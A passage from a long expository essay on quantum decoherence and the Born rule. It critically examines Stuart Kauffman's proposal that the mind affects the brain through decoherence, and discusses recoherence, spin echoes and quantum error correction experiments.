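Even calling the diagonal entries "probabilities" assumes the Born rule. Physicists get a density matrix for the system alone by averaging over the states of the environment, using weights from the Born rule. The rule also justifies ignoring small off-diagonal entries, because a small amplitude is unimportant only if it means a small probability. Deriving the Born rule from decoherence is therefore circular. Zurek acknowledges in *Probabilities from Entanglement, Born's Rule from Envariance* that such a derivation "courts circularity".

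His alternative uses entanglement but never averages over the environment. He calls it envariance, short for environment-assisted invariance. A joint state is envariant under a change to the system if a second change, made only to the environment, can undo the effect. Schlosshauer and Fine, in *On Zurek's derivation of the Born rule*, set out the argument for an equal superposition in which the two environment states are perfectly distinguishable:

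$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle|E_0\rangle + |1\rangle|E_1\rangle\right)$$

1. The system and environment are perfectly correlated, so |0⟩ has the same probability as |*E*₀⟩, and |1⟩ has the same probability as |*E*₁⟩.
2. A physicist swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩ in the system, which pairs |1⟩ with |*E*₀⟩. The swap does not touch the environment, so |*E*₀⟩ keeps its probability. |1⟩ therefore now has the probability that |0⟩ had at the start.
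3. The physicist swaps |*E*₀⟩ and |*E*₁⟩ in the environment. This does not touch the system, so the probability of |1⟩ stays the same.
4. The two swaps together restore the original joint state, so |1⟩ must also have its own original probability. The original probabilities of |0⟩ and |1⟩ are therefore equal, and each is 1/2.

Unequal amplitudes require one more step. If |*a*|² is 2/3 and |*b*|² is 1/3, the physicist can use another part of the environment to divide the |0⟩ component in two, which gives three components of equal size. Swapping shows that each has a probability of 1/3. Two of them contain |0⟩, so the probability of |0⟩ is 2/3, as the Born rule requires.

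Schlosshauer and Fine consider the approach promising, but they identify assumptions about probability that the Schrödinger equation does not supply. One is that perfectly correlated states have equal probabilities, and another is that changing the environment alone cannot alter the system's probabilities. Both are plausible, and Zurek later stated his assumptions more openly. *Understanding quantum measurement from the solution of dynamical models* (2011) raises a more basic objection, that a system entangled with its environment is not in either definite state, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to its being in one. Envariance may show what the probabilities must be if outcomes occur, but it does not show that only one outcome occurs.

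### What the interpretations add

The main interpretations of quantum mechanics fill this gap in different ways, and they differ over whether a measurement involves an event that an agent could settle.

In Hugh Everett's many-worlds view, from 1957, the superposition of readings is the final result, so there is no single outcome to explain. Each component of the superposition contains a detector with one reading and an experimenter who sees it. Adler's contradiction does not arise, because it assumes that only one reading occurs. Critics used to object that a quantum state can be divided into "worlds" in many ways, just as the electron and detector can be described in terms of "up" and "down" or "right" and "left". Decoherence answers this objection by picking out components that develop independently and keep stable records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is largely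 why philosophers of physics returned to Everett's theory in the 1990s.

Probability is harder to explain on the many-worlds view, because it is unclear what a chance of 1/2 means if both outcomes are certain to occur. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to derive the Born rule from principles of rational choice. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, objects that Wallace's use of decoherence assumes the rule from the start.

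If the woman's brain were in a superposition of "arm up" and "arm down" states, both movements would occur, each in its own branch. Her deliberation could still cause the movement within a branch through ordinary physical processes. But the whole state evolves deterministically and no event selects one branch over the other, so nothing is left undetermined for her to decide.

The theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds particles that always have definite positions. The quantum state guides their motion. When a detector interacts with an electron, the components for "up" and "down" move apart, and the particles end up in only one of them. The empty component still exists but no longer affects them, so the state seems to have collapsed. Decoherence extends this account to everyday objects, since it usually separates components with different positions.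 It also explains how the particles can move classically, even though Newtonian paths often cross and the theory does not allow two possible paths of an isolated system to do so. Once decoherence has separated the components, the paths of particles in different components can cross.

Bohm's theory therefore has single outcomes, but the particles' starting positions and the quantum state determine them. In this theory, an outcome in the woman's brain looks random only because nobody can know the positions precisely enough. She could settle the outcome only in the way anyone settles anything in a deterministic world.

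Objective collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions of large objects actually end. In the best-known version, which GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle's quantum state contracts around one position at random times. This happens to a given particle about once every several hundred million years. But an object with 6 × 10²³ particles, about the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon, would undergo tens of millions of contractions each second. If a needle is in a superposition of pointing in two directions, a single contraction is enough to leave it pointing in one, because the positions of all its particles are entangled.

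Decoherence is usually faster than this kind of collapse, so by the time a collapse happens, the alternatives are already definite needle positions. This also makes collapse hard to detect, because the evidence for it would be a loss of interference, and decoherence has already removed the interference. A clear test needs an object large enough for the theory to predict a collapse but well shielded from its surroundings. Experiments with heavy particles, such as the sodium clusters, are steps towards such a test.

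If such a theory is true, measurements do involve events that nothing earlier determines. In Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's equations, these collapses are random, with fixed probabilities, and no one's reasons affect them. A theorist could suggest that an agent settles some of them, but that would be an addition to the equations.

Older views associated with Copenhagen draw a boundary between a quantum system and something outside it, such as a classical apparatus or an observer. In von Neumann's example of a temperature measurement, a physicist can apply the collapse rule to the thermometer, the observer's retina or the optic nerve and get the same predictions. Decoherence helps explain why, because interference between the alternatives is already negligible at each of these stages. Since the predictions are the same, they cannot show where a collapse happens, or whether it is a physical event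 at all. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer explicitly claimed in 1939 that consciousness causes collapse, which von Neumann had not done, and Eugene Wigner later developed the idea.

Others in this tradition treat collapse as a change in what someone knows. Peierls (1991) replied to Bell in *In defence of ‘measurement’* that the quantum state represents knowledge of a system. In his essay, Bell had already asked of the similar term "information" whose information it was, and about what. QBists can answer the first half of that question, because they take the quantum state to express one agent's degrees of belief. They can use decoherence to work out what an agent should expect. But they cannot easily use it to explain how a world containing agents came about, because on their view the quantum state does not describe that world.

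Copenhagen-type views leave undetermined both the result of a measurement and which measurement the experimenter makes. The choice of measurement looks more like an action, and Stapp's theory starts from it. Sánchez Cañizares (2016), in *Neuroscience and quantum mechanics*, argues that because the quantum state does not determine such choices, the causal closure of the physical world is untenable. This conclusion is too strong, because a description that puts the experimenter outside the quantum system also leaves out her heartbeat, and that omission does not show that her heartbeat has no physical cause. The conclusion also depends on the interpretation, since in Everett's and Bohm's theories the experimenter is part of the physical system and her choices follow from its state.

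### No act of choice and no proof of determinism

Only some interpretations include an undetermined event, and in those the event comes from the collapse rule, not from decoherence. This is a problem for Kauffman, who treats decoherence itself as the event through which the mind affects the brain. Decoherence leaves the diagonal entries unchanged, so it neither determines what the woman chooses nor gives her an opportunity to choose.

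For the same reason, decoherence does not show that the brain is deterministic. Critics of quantum theories of mind often cite it to explain why the brain behaves classically. Sánchez Cañizares replies that decoherence removes interference but leaves the theory statistical. A brain's next state can still be a matter of chance even when no interference is detectable.

Decoherence can spread quantum uncertainty into ordinary events. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. An isolated quantum system cannot behave this way, because unitary evolution preserves the overlap between any two states. Zurek and Juan Pablo Paz showed in 1994 that the components produced by decoherence can behave chaotically. These components follow nearly Newtonian paths with small random deviations, which chaos then magnifies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,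 much of the weather's unpredictability is therefore quantum indeterminacy.

Kauffman's billiard balls are another example. Quantum mechanics prevents the position of a 170-gram ball from staying defined to better than about 10⁻¹⁷ metres over one second. If the ball travels half a metre between collisions, each collision magnifies an error in its position roughly tenfold. On an ideal frictionless table, the uncertainty would therefore reach a centimetre after about 15 collisions. Newton's laws are accurate enough for any player over one or two collisions, but they do not fix every later position, although Kauffman's argument assumes they do.

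Whether anything similar happens in the brain depends on how strongly nerve cells amplify small differences, which decoherence theory alone does not determine. Whether the result would be truly random depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, because Everett's and Bohm's theories are both deterministic at the level of the whole system. Even true randomness would be compatible with causal closure in the wide sense if earlier physical events fixed the probabilities.

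Sánchez Cañizares also argues that decoherence cannot explain a classical brain without bringing in the mind, because someone must first divide the world into a system and an environment. In Adler's example, however, a silver atom passes through an apparatus of iron and copper surrounded by air, and the division between the three is not subjective because they consist of different kinds of atoms. The division is less clear in the brain, where water and the same kinds of ions lie on both sides of any boundary a physicist might draw around a nerve cell. But the choice of boundary changes only the calculation, because the cell's molecules collide with their neighbours whether or not anyone has chosen one.

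## Kauffman's proposal: the mind affects the brain by decohering

Stuart Kauffman first proposed that the mind works through decoherence in his book *Reinventing the Sacred* (2008), and he expanded the argument in 2009. The proposal is his answer to the billiard table problem, which is that the mind has nothing left to do.

### The argument of 2009

The argument has five steps:

1. The mind and brain together form a quantum system that repeatedly loses its coherence and regains it.
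2. When part of this system decoheres, it passes from a range of quantum possibilities to a state that is classical for all practical purposes.
3. The classical state of the brain therefore changes.
4. Decoherence is a loss of phase information to the environment, which Kauffman says is "not a causal process in any sense". (Phase information is what the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix record.)
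5. The mind therefore has "acausal consequences" for the brain. This respects causal closure, which concerns only causes, and it saves the mind from being an epiphenomenon.

Kauffman pictures the coherent regions of the brain as pink and the decohered regions as grey, with each small volume turning from pink to grey and back. He explains how one thought leads to another with the Schrödinger equation, which describes how the coherent mind changes over time. He calls this unitary evolution acausal too, but it is deterministic, so a mind that stayed coherent would be no freer than billiard balls obeying Newton's laws.

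For a physical basis, Kauffman points to electrons that pass between neighbouring proteins through one or two water molecules. Proteins are crowded together inside cells, so these links might form a web within and between cells. He suggests changing the water content of cells to make them swell or shrink, which would change the gaps between proteins, and then checking whether electron transfer changes. A positive result would show that electrons cross these gaps, but it would reveal little about the mind, since liver cells are just as crowded as nerve cells.

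Kauffman acknowledged the theory's weaknesses. He called the scientific grounds for a quantum mind "presently weak" and his own physical picture unlikely, though "not impossible at all". He also wrote that he had made no progress on qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of a rose. The theory therefore doesn't meet the requirement that an action depend on the agent's conscious state, because nothing in it ties the quantum system to what a person experiences.

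### The poised realm

With the physicist Gábor Vattay and the engineer Samuli Niiranen, Kauffman developed the idea of a "poised realm" between the quantum and classical worlds. They describe it as a graph with two axes. One runs from full coherence to classical behaviour, and a system moves along it as it decoheres or recoheres. The other runs from order through a critical point to chaos. Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic classical system but not in an ordered one, such as a pendulum. For quantum systems, this axis describes how far an electron or a packet of energy can spread, from one small region of an ordered system to the whole of a chaotic one.

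The second axis matters because it affects the first. In *Quantum biology on the edge of quantum chaos*, Vattay, Kauffman and Niiranen (2012) modelled a packet of energy hopping around a ring of 25 light-absorbing molecules while random disturbances from the surroundings destroyed its coherence. They varied how much the molecules differed in energy. When the differences were small, the packet spread freely and coherence faded exponentially. When the differences were large, the packet hardly moved and coherence faded far more slowly. At the critical point between the two, the packet could still travel and kept some coherence for longer. Vattay and his colleagues suggest that living things have evolved to be near this point.

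In the model, however, the gain at the critical point is small. The coherence time, in the model's own units, was between 182 and 248 below the critical point and 266 at it. It rose to about 16,000 only when the energy differences were twice the critical value, where the packet had little chance of reaching the far side of the ring. One advantage of the critical point is that the last of the coherence decays as a power of time rather than exponentially.

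The evidence for the order–chaos axis comes from the energy levels of molecules. *Quantum Criticality at the Origin of Life* (Vattay, Salahub and colleagues, 2015) compares the gaps between neighbouring levels with the patterns that theory predicts for each regime. The levels of an ordered system fall at random, so many lie very close together, while those of a chaotic system repel each other and are more evenly spaced. In the table, *s* is a gap divided by the average gap, and the percentages follow from the formulas.

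| Regime | Distribution of gaps | Gaps under a tenth of the average | Gaps over three times the average | Molecules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | $e^{-s}$ | 9.5% | 5.0% | Silk, DNA, octadecane |
| Critical | $4s\,e^{-2s}$ | 1.8% | 1.7% | Myoglobin, sucrose, vitamin B12 |
| Chaotic | $\tfrac{\pi s}{2}e^{-\pi s^2/4}$ | 0.8% | 0.1% | Testosterone, progesterone |

The 6,328 gaps for myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, followed the critical curve to within 3 percent. Two other proteins and most of the smaller molecules active in cell chemistry did the same.

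In 2014 Kauffman described this evidence as measured absorption spectra of hundreds of molecules, almost half of them ordered and almost half critical. But Vattay and colleagues calculated the levels they published in 2015, using atomic positions from databases and an approximate method that treats the repulsion between electrons only as an average. The pattern is striking, but laboratory measurements have not yet confirmed it.

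Even a confirmed pattern would give little support to Kauffman's theory of mind. The levels are those of an isolated molecule, so they do not show how long it would stay coherent in water. Table sugar also shows criticality. Kauffman argues that the poised realm is real because both of its axes are real, but every system has a position on both axes, just as every person has a height and a weight. For his theory to work, systems in the brain must move back and forth along the coherence axis in step with what a person thinks.

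In the main published criticism of the theory, *A review of "Reinventing the Sacred"* (2008), Jeffrey Goldstein traces the poised state to Kauffman's long-standing argument that life evolves towards the "edge of chaos", a border zone where complex behaviour is supposed to flourish. Goldstein suspects that Kauffman chose decoherence because it offered another border zone. He adds that later researchers repeated the computer experiments behind the edge of chaos and failed to find the special abilities claimed for it. This casts doubt on the idea's origin, but the 2012 model rests on separate physics and has to be judged on its own results.

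The return to coherence is a further problem. Kauffman cites quantum error correction as proof that it is possible. In the 2012 paper, though, the system regains its purity when one of the molecules absorbs a new photon, which starts the process afresh without restoring the superposition that the surroundings had destroyed.

### Is decoherence a causal process?

Decoherence is causal by ordinary standards. Scientists usually identify a cause by changing one thing and watching another respond, and adding gas to an interferometer makes the interference of fullerenes fade. Kauffman's own work with Vattay and Niiranen also describes decoherence in causal terms. The environment "exerts time dependent forces on the system", and this heat bath "destroys quantum coherence".

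During decoherence, the system and its environment together evolve deterministically. The process looks random only to someone who cannot keep track of the environment.

Kauffman's example of an acausal event is radioactive decay, where on the standard view nothing determines when a particular atom will decay. But that randomness comes from collapse, and Kauffman could attribute it to decoherence in 2009 only because he took the two to be identical. They are different, so quantum chance does not support the fourth step of his argument.

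He also defends the fourth step on the grounds that a quantum state consists of possibilities, which he thinks cannot push anything. In 2014 he supported this by writing that the Schrödinger equation "has no energy term", so whatever is waving cannot be matter or energy. This is wrong, because the term that drives all change in the equation, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy, and the part of it that describes the interaction with the environment produces decoherence. Decoherence doesn't require an exchange of energy, but causation doesn't either, since someone's failure to water a plant can kill it.

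Kauffman also argued in 2009 that no law governs decoherence in detail, a claim he hoped would make room for responsible free will. He borrowed the reasoning from the philosopher Karl Popper. Suppose a molecule emits a pair of entangled particles, and detectors later pick them up. Because nothing travels faster than light, some distant influences that could not have reached the molecule when it emitted the particles can reach the detectors later. An observer beside the molecule therefore cannot predict what will happen at the detectors. Kauffman concludes that no law connects the earlier situation with the later one.

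The conclusion does not follow. The same limit applies in a purely classical world, where an observer cannot predict the arrival of a light signal that has not yet reached them, even though the signal obeys deterministic laws. The argument shows that one observer has too little information to predict the result, but events the observer doesn't know about could still determine it. Kauffman proposed looking for unstable statistics in interference experiments with increasingly complex objects, at the size where the interference starts to fade. So far, the interference of fullerenes has faded as the known laws predict.

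Goldstein has a different objection to the word "acausal". He argues that "having consequences for" something is the same as acting on it. Saying that an engine has consequences for a car's movement is only a clumsy way of saying that it makes the car move. He writes that if a change of wording could solve the mind–body problem, there would have been no problem in the first place.

Goldstein is right about the engine, but some consequences are not effects. When a man dies, his wife becomes a widow at that instant, however far away she is, and no signal has to reach her. In a similar example from Kauffman's later writing, a shop puts up a sign saying it has closed for good, and the possibility of meeting a friend there tomorrow vanishes at once. But nothing in the widow's body changes at the moment her husband dies. For the woman at the meeting to raise her arm, charged atoms have to cross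 the membranes of her nerve cells and her muscles have to contract. Renaming the mind's contribution does not exempt these physical changes from causal closure in the wide sense.

### What decoherence can change

Decoherence cannot by itself select "arm up" or "arm down", but a system usually keeps changing after it decoheres, and the loss of interference can affect what happens next.

A system with two states shows how. It starts in |0⟩ and turns steadily into |1⟩. During the first half of the process, the two states change as follows:

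$$|0\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\right) \qquad |1\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|1\rangle - |0\rangle\right)$$

The second half repeats the change. If nothing disturbs the system, the result is

$$|0\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\right) \to \tfrac12\left(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\right) + \tfrac12\left(|1\rangle - |0\rangle\right) = |1\rangle$$

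The two contributions to |0⟩ cancel and the two contributions to |1⟩ add up, so the system ends in |1⟩ with certainty.

Now suppose the environment fully decoheres the system at the halfway point. The probabilities at that moment are still one half each, but the system now behaves like the coin-toss mixture, in which half the cases continue from |0⟩ and half from |1⟩. Both kinds of case have an even chance of ending in |1⟩, so the overall probability of ending in |1⟩ falls from 1 to 1/2. If some coherence survives, the probability is (1 + *r*)/2, as in the sideways spin measurement, where *r* is again the environment's overlap.

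If |1⟩ were a brain state that makes the woman's arm go up, decoherence would have reduced the chance of that movement from certainty to one half. Decoherence would then meet the first requirement for a mechanism of agency, because it could change what her body does. This is the best support that physics offers for Kauffman's third step.

The effect is limited, though. If full decoherence strikes when the system already has a probability *p* of being in |1⟩, the final probability of |1⟩ is

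$$(1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This is 0.82 when *p* is 0.1, falls to a minimum of 0.5 at the halfway point, and then rises again. A single episode can therefore make the movement uncertain but not unlikely. In a process that would otherwise return the system to |0⟩, one episode can raise the chance of |1⟩ from 0 to at most one half. Many episodes in quick succession can have a larger effect, and Stapp's theory depends on this.

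Decoherence acts in a similar way in the ring of 25 molecules. In the equation that Vattay, Kauffman and Niiranen used, the term for decoherence is zero on the diagonal, so it never directly changes the chance of finding the energy on a given molecule. It changes those chances only later, as the energy hops. When the energy can spread freely, it soon has the same 1/25 chance of being on any molecule, wherever it started. Decoherence in Kauffman's own model therefore evens out the chances of the alternatives, whereas a decision has to favour one of them.

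### Does the difference belong to the mind?

In the two-state example, the size of the difference depends on *r*, which depends on how the environment responds to the system. Without the environment, the system always ends in |1⟩. The same equations apply to an electron in a laboratory, where nobody attributes the result to the electron's mind.

A defender of Kauffman could reply that decoherence requires a superposition as well as an environment, and the superposition belongs to the mind. People say that striking a match caused a fire, even though the match also needed oxygen to burn. The reply is fair, but it shows only that if the mind is the quantum system, then it is one of the causes of what happens.

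But this defence gives up the claim that the mind acts acausally, and it brings back a difficulty that Kauffman himself had raised. His paper ends by describing the proposal as a form of the mind–brain identity theory. He had objected to the usual version of that theory by raising Silberstein's question about what the mental aspect of a brain event does. The same question applies to a decohering system, because its amplitudes and its interaction with the environment are enough to calculate every probability, without reference to how it feels to be that system. If the question is a good objection to a classical identity theory, it is equally good against a quantum one. If it is not, a classical brain could have an effective mind, and Kauffman would not need decoherence.

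Another reply is that the mind might control how fast decoherence happens. In the ring, coherence lasted longer when the molecules' energies differed more. If the woman's support for the motion altered certain proteins so that they stayed coherent, her arm would be certain to go up, and if she were undecided, decoherence would leave it to chance. The difference would then depend on her state of mind, which would meet the second requirement. However, something would have to alter the proteins in the right way at the right time, and the obvious candidate is the ordinary activity of her nerve cells. That activity would then determine whether her arm went up, and it could move her arm without any quantum system in between.

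Finally, a defender can add the mind's influence as a new assumption. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023) does this for collapse. It argues that even if a quantum brain state produces the mind, the mind need not have any effect. Quantum jumps affect later brain states, but this effect "does not have to be attributed to the action of the conscious mind". A theorist may therefore postulate that the mind chooses the outcome of each jump, which the paper acknowledges is a step towards interactive dualism. This helps Kauffman's original theory less, because decoherence does not produce a single outcome for the mind to choose.

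### From decoherence to measurement

By 2014 Kauffman had added measurement to decoherence as a second way in which a quantum mind could have acausal consequences. He noted that researchers no longer seemed to think decoherence could account for measurement, so he could not treat the two as the same, as he had in 2009. He also pointed out that people never see a superposition, only the results of measurements, such as a spot at one place on a film. He inferred that conscious experience goes with measurement, and suggested that the unconscious mind might be the coherent part.

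Kauffman kept a smaller role for decoherence in explaining how the brain combines features into one experience. A person looking at a yellow triangle and a blue square sees the yellow as belonging to the triangle, although separate brain areas may process colour and shape. Kauffman suggests that entanglement between these areas joins the features. Decoherence broadens the range of wavelengths that a molecule absorbs, so a molecule could gain and lose the ability to absorb the light that entangles it with others as it decoheres and recoheres. But entanglement gives only correlated results, which ordinary nerve signals can also produce, and a correlation between two brain areas does not explain why there is one experience and not two.

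Kauffman's new theory divides reality into *Res potentia* and *Res extensa*. *Res potentia* consists of "Possibles", which are real but do not obey the law of the excluded middle (the rule that a statement is either true or false), while *Res extensa* consists of "Actuals", which do obey it. For example, it is not a contradiction to say that a photon possibly went through the left slit and possibly did not. Measurement turns Possibles into Actuals, and each new Actual immediately changes what is possible next. Kauffman considers this a dualism, but not a substance dualism like Descartes's, because possibilities are not substances.

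Kauffman proposes that the mind converts Possibles into Actuals. In *Is the Brain-Mind Quantum?*, Kauffman and Radin (2021) hypothesize that mind "acausally mediates" this process. In their account of the brain, decoherence is again the old reason for doubting that quantum effects could survive in living cells. A more recent summary, Closer to Truth's *Kauffman's Mind Mediating Possibles to Actuals*, cites a 2023 personal communication and gives the argument that no physical cause can turn a Possible into an Actual, which suggests that the mind does it.

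This reasoning has two weak points. First, Kauffman argues that no physical cause converts Possibles into Actuals because "X is possible" does not logically imply "X is actual". But the lack of a logical implication does not rule out a physical cause. The possibility of rain does not imply that it will rain, yet damp air and falling pressure cause rain. Second, even if no physical cause converts Possibles into Actuals, the conversion may have no cause at all and happen by pure chance, as collapse does in the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, which involves no mind.

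The move to measurement repairs part of the original theory. A measurement has a single outcome, so the mind now has something to settle. Kauffman also answers Goldstein's complaint that the 2008 version did not mention a single neuron or brain mechanism. He suggests that the measurements might take place in receptor proteins at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, where they could affect the voltage of the receiving cell and so whether it fires.

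Kauffman also proposes a genetic test. Researchers would breed fruit flies that need less and less ether to become unconscious, find the proteins that had changed, and check whether those proteins fail to make some quantum measurement that the normal ones make. He admits he does not know which measurement to look for. The changed proteins might also make the flies more sensitive to ether through ordinary nerve cell function, so the test could not easily confirm the theory.

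A more serious difficulty is that the theory leaves unclear whose consciousness affects the brain. Kauffman points out that a single photon can trigger a light-sensitive cell in the eye, but a person needs higher brain areas to see anything. He therefore calls measurement necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Later in the same paper, he proposes that conscious observation is necessary for measurement. Every measurement would then involve some consciousness, and he accepts that electrons are conscious when they measure one another. But then the consciousness acting on a receptor protein in the voting woman's brain could belong to the protein or to one of its electrons. Nothing in the theory connects her reasons for raising her arm with what an electron in her synapse experiences.

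Kauffman called the 2014 theory his best attempt at the mind–body problem, but also "highly speculative", in an interview with the journalist John Horgan for Scientific American, *Scientific Seeker Stuart Kauffman on Free Will, God, ESP and Other Mysteries*.

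## Whether decoherence can be reversed, and what reversal undoes

Kauffman's theory requires the brain to regain coherence repeatedly. He concedes that lost phase information "typically cannot, in any practical way, be recovered". But he says that a theorem by the mathematician Peter Shor assures recoherence, and that two papers by the physicist Hans Briegel and his colleagues show it happening.

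The word "recoherence" covers four processes. If the environment is very small, lost coherence can return by itself, which is called a revival. An experimenter can reverse the evolution of a system and its environment, which produces an echo. Quantum error correction can repair a state that someone encoded beforehand. A physical process can also put a decohered system into a new coherent state. Only the first three processes restore the lost state. Shor's theorem concerns error correction, whereas Briegel's models produce new coherent states.

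### Revival in a small environment

In Zurek's spin model with a single environment spin, the overlap *r* is cos(2*gt*). The interference disappears as *r* falls from 1 to 0, but the environment spin keeps rotating. At time *t* = π/(2*g*), both of the system's alternatives have rotated it into the same state, apart from a sign. The environment spin then contains no record of the alternative, and the interference is back at full strength. The cycle repeats as long as nothing else disturbs the two spins.

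If several environment spins rotate at different rates, the interference returns only when nearly all of them line up again at once. The table gives rough estimates of the average wait until at least half of the interference returns, assuming the spins' angles are independent.

| Environment spins | Wait, in single-spin periods | Wait if the period is 38 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38 nanoseconds |
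| 8 | 90 | 3.5 microseconds |
| 20 | 10⁹ | about 40 seconds |
| 100 | 10⁸⁰ | more than 10⁷² seconds |

The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so for a hundred spins the revival exists only on paper.

In the 1997 paper *Reversible decoherence of a mesoscopic superposition of field states*, Jean-Michel Raimond, Michel Brune and Serge Haroche, of the Paris group that had observed coherence fade in a cavity, proposed testing such revivals by using a second cavity as the environment of the first. Each time the field passed into the second cavity and back, the coherence would vanish and then return in a sharp peak. In *Modelling the Recoherence of Mesoscopic Superpositions in Dissipative Environments*, Mokarzel, Salgueiro and Nemes calculated how much leakage the experiment could tolerate. With damping at 1 percent of the strength of the coupling between the cavities, the second peak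 was still about 70 percent as high as the first. At 5 percent, the second peak disappeared unless the two phases in the superposition were close together.

Zheng, Lü and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of the Transition from Reversible to Irreversible Decoherence*, tested the idea with superconducting qubits (systems with two energy levels) in place of the second cavity. They put a microwave resonator into a superposition of being empty and holding about 11 photons, and coupled it to between one and eight qubits in their lower level. An empty resonator leaves a qubit in that level, while one holding photons drives it to the upper level and back. With one qubit, the interference was weakest after 19 nanoseconds, when the qubit's level showed whether the resonator held photons. After 38 nanoseconds the qubit was back in its lower level in either case, and the interference had nearly returned.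 The recovery was incomplete because the field had no definite number of photons, and each number drives the qubit at a slightly different rate.

Adding qubits with different rates weakened the revival. With all eight, the information about the field reached its maximum after 15 nanoseconds and stayed there, and the researchers did not see the interference return. One qubit in its upper level is enough to show that the resonator is full, so all eight would have had to return to the lower level together for the interference to return.

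Photons that escape from a cavity altogether do not come back, but better isolation can slow their loss. *Reconstruction of non-classical cavity field states with snapshots of their decoherence* (2008) reports that the Paris group had extended the decoherence time of a cavity field from 38 microseconds in 1996 to 17 milliseconds.

### Reversing the dynamics with an echo

Erwin Hahn discovered the spin echo in 1950. Spins in a magnet rotate at slightly different rates because the field varies from place to place, so they drift out of step and their combined signal fades. A short pulse then flips every spin, which puts the fast ones as far behind as they had been ahead. After an equal time they are back in step, like runners who all turn round at the same moment and reach the starting line together. In the ten qubits on the chip that Zheng and colleagues used, coherence lasted 1.6 to 3.2 microseconds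 without an echo and 8.0 to 11.7 microseconds with one.

Much of what a spin echo reverses is noise in Zurek's sense, where the surroundings disturb the system but keep no record of it. An echo can also reverse entanglement, and Zurek's spin model shows how. Suppose that an experimenter swaps the system's states |0⟩ and |1⟩ at time *t*. Each environment spin that had been rotating one way now rotates the other way. After a further time *s* the overlap is

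$$r = \cos(2g_1(t-s))\times\cos(2g_2(t-s))\times\cdots\times\cos(2g_N(t-s))$$

When *s* equals *t*, every cosine is 1 and the coherence is fully restored, however many spins there are. Without the single pulse on the system, this recovery would take longer than the age of the universe.

The echo works only because the environment spins interact with nothing except the system. If three of them, each contributing a factor of 0.5, drift away just before the pulse, the echo restores the other factors but *r* rises only to 1/8. The Paris group produced an echo of this kind in 2005. According to *Entanglement and decoherence of N atoms and a mesoscopic field*, a pulse on the atoms reverses their joint evolution with the field and so induces a revival. *Dissipative dynamics of circuit-QED in the mesoscopic regime* (2007) adds that the revival proves the field was in a superposition, and that photon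 loss from the cavity was one of the main limits on the method.

In living tissue, a water molecule that has struck a protein collides with its neighbours almost at once, and they collide with theirs. An echo would have to reverse all of those motions too.

### What quantum error correction requires

Shor's scheme, published in 1995, uses the fact that decoherence is equivalent to a random change of sign. If the "down" part of a superposition changes sign with probability (1 − *r*)/2, the off-diagonal entries are multiplied by *r*. In an equal superposition, this change turns "right" into "left".

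A simple code against such errors stores the amplitudes *a* and *b* in three qubits instead of one:

$$a\,|\text{right, right, right}\rangle + b\,|\text{left, left, left}\rangle$$

An engineer then checks whether the first and second qubits point the same way, and whether the second and third do. If only the first pair points in different directions, the first qubit has flipped, and the engineer flips it back. The checks identify the flipped qubit without revealing whether the qubits point right or left, so they don't change *a* and *b*. The repair fails only when two or more qubits flip, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time if each has a 1 percent chance of flipping.

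The three-qubit code does not catch errors that turn "up" into "down". Shor's code uses nine qubits, and *Towards Robust Quantum Computation* explains that it corrects any error on a single qubit. *New Trends in Quantum Computing* states an important assumption behind this code, that the qubits decohere independently of one another.

The method works only if someone encodes the state before the damage occurs, because an unprotected qubit holds no record of its earlier state. It also needs spare qubits, called ancillas, to hold the results of the checks. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation* describes how engineers prepare the ancillas in special states, so that measuring them reveals the errors and nothing about the stored data. Because the ancillas accumulate information about errors, the computer needs a constant supply of fresh or reset ones. Kauffman writes that recoherence works through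 the input of "information", but a large part of error correction is removing unwanted information.

Finally, the hardware must be good enough. More qubits can correct more errors, but they also produce more. If *p* is the error rate of the components and *p*ₜₕ is a threshold that depends on the code, the error rate of the stored state is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

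Here *d* is the distance of the code, and a code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Below the threshold, each increase of *d* by 2 divides the error rate by *p*ₜₕ/*p*. Above it, enlarging the code raises the error rate.

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2024) reduced errors by a factor of 2.14 with each such increase. Their largest memory used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle of checks, and lasted 2.4 times as long as its best single qubit. In separate tests with a simpler code, bursts of correlated errors occurred about once an hour and limited the benefit of larger codes.

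*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Quantinuum has since achieved a factor of about 12 with trapped barium ions, in runs of 20 cycles each.

| Distance | Qubits | Failed runs | Error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

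The last figure is based on only three failures and could easily be off by half, but the trend is clear. Lavasani and colleagues measured and reset the ancillas in every cycle. They also used lasers to return ions that had strayed into one of six unwanted energy levels, because one stray ion can spread errors to many others.

Enzymes in cells repair damaged DNA by using the intact strand as a template, but this requires reading the stored sequence, which a quantum code must avoid. Cells also have the energy to remove disorder, as quantum computers do. But Kauffman names no structure in the brain that encodes a quantum state across many molecules, compares the molecules without revealing the state, and resets its ancillas. Google's checks take about a microsecond, well within the lifetime of its qubits. If decoherence in the brain takes a femtosecond, as Kauffman says it normally does, the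 brain's checks would have to be faster than the quickest vibrations of a hydrogen atom in a molecule, which take about ten femtoseconds.

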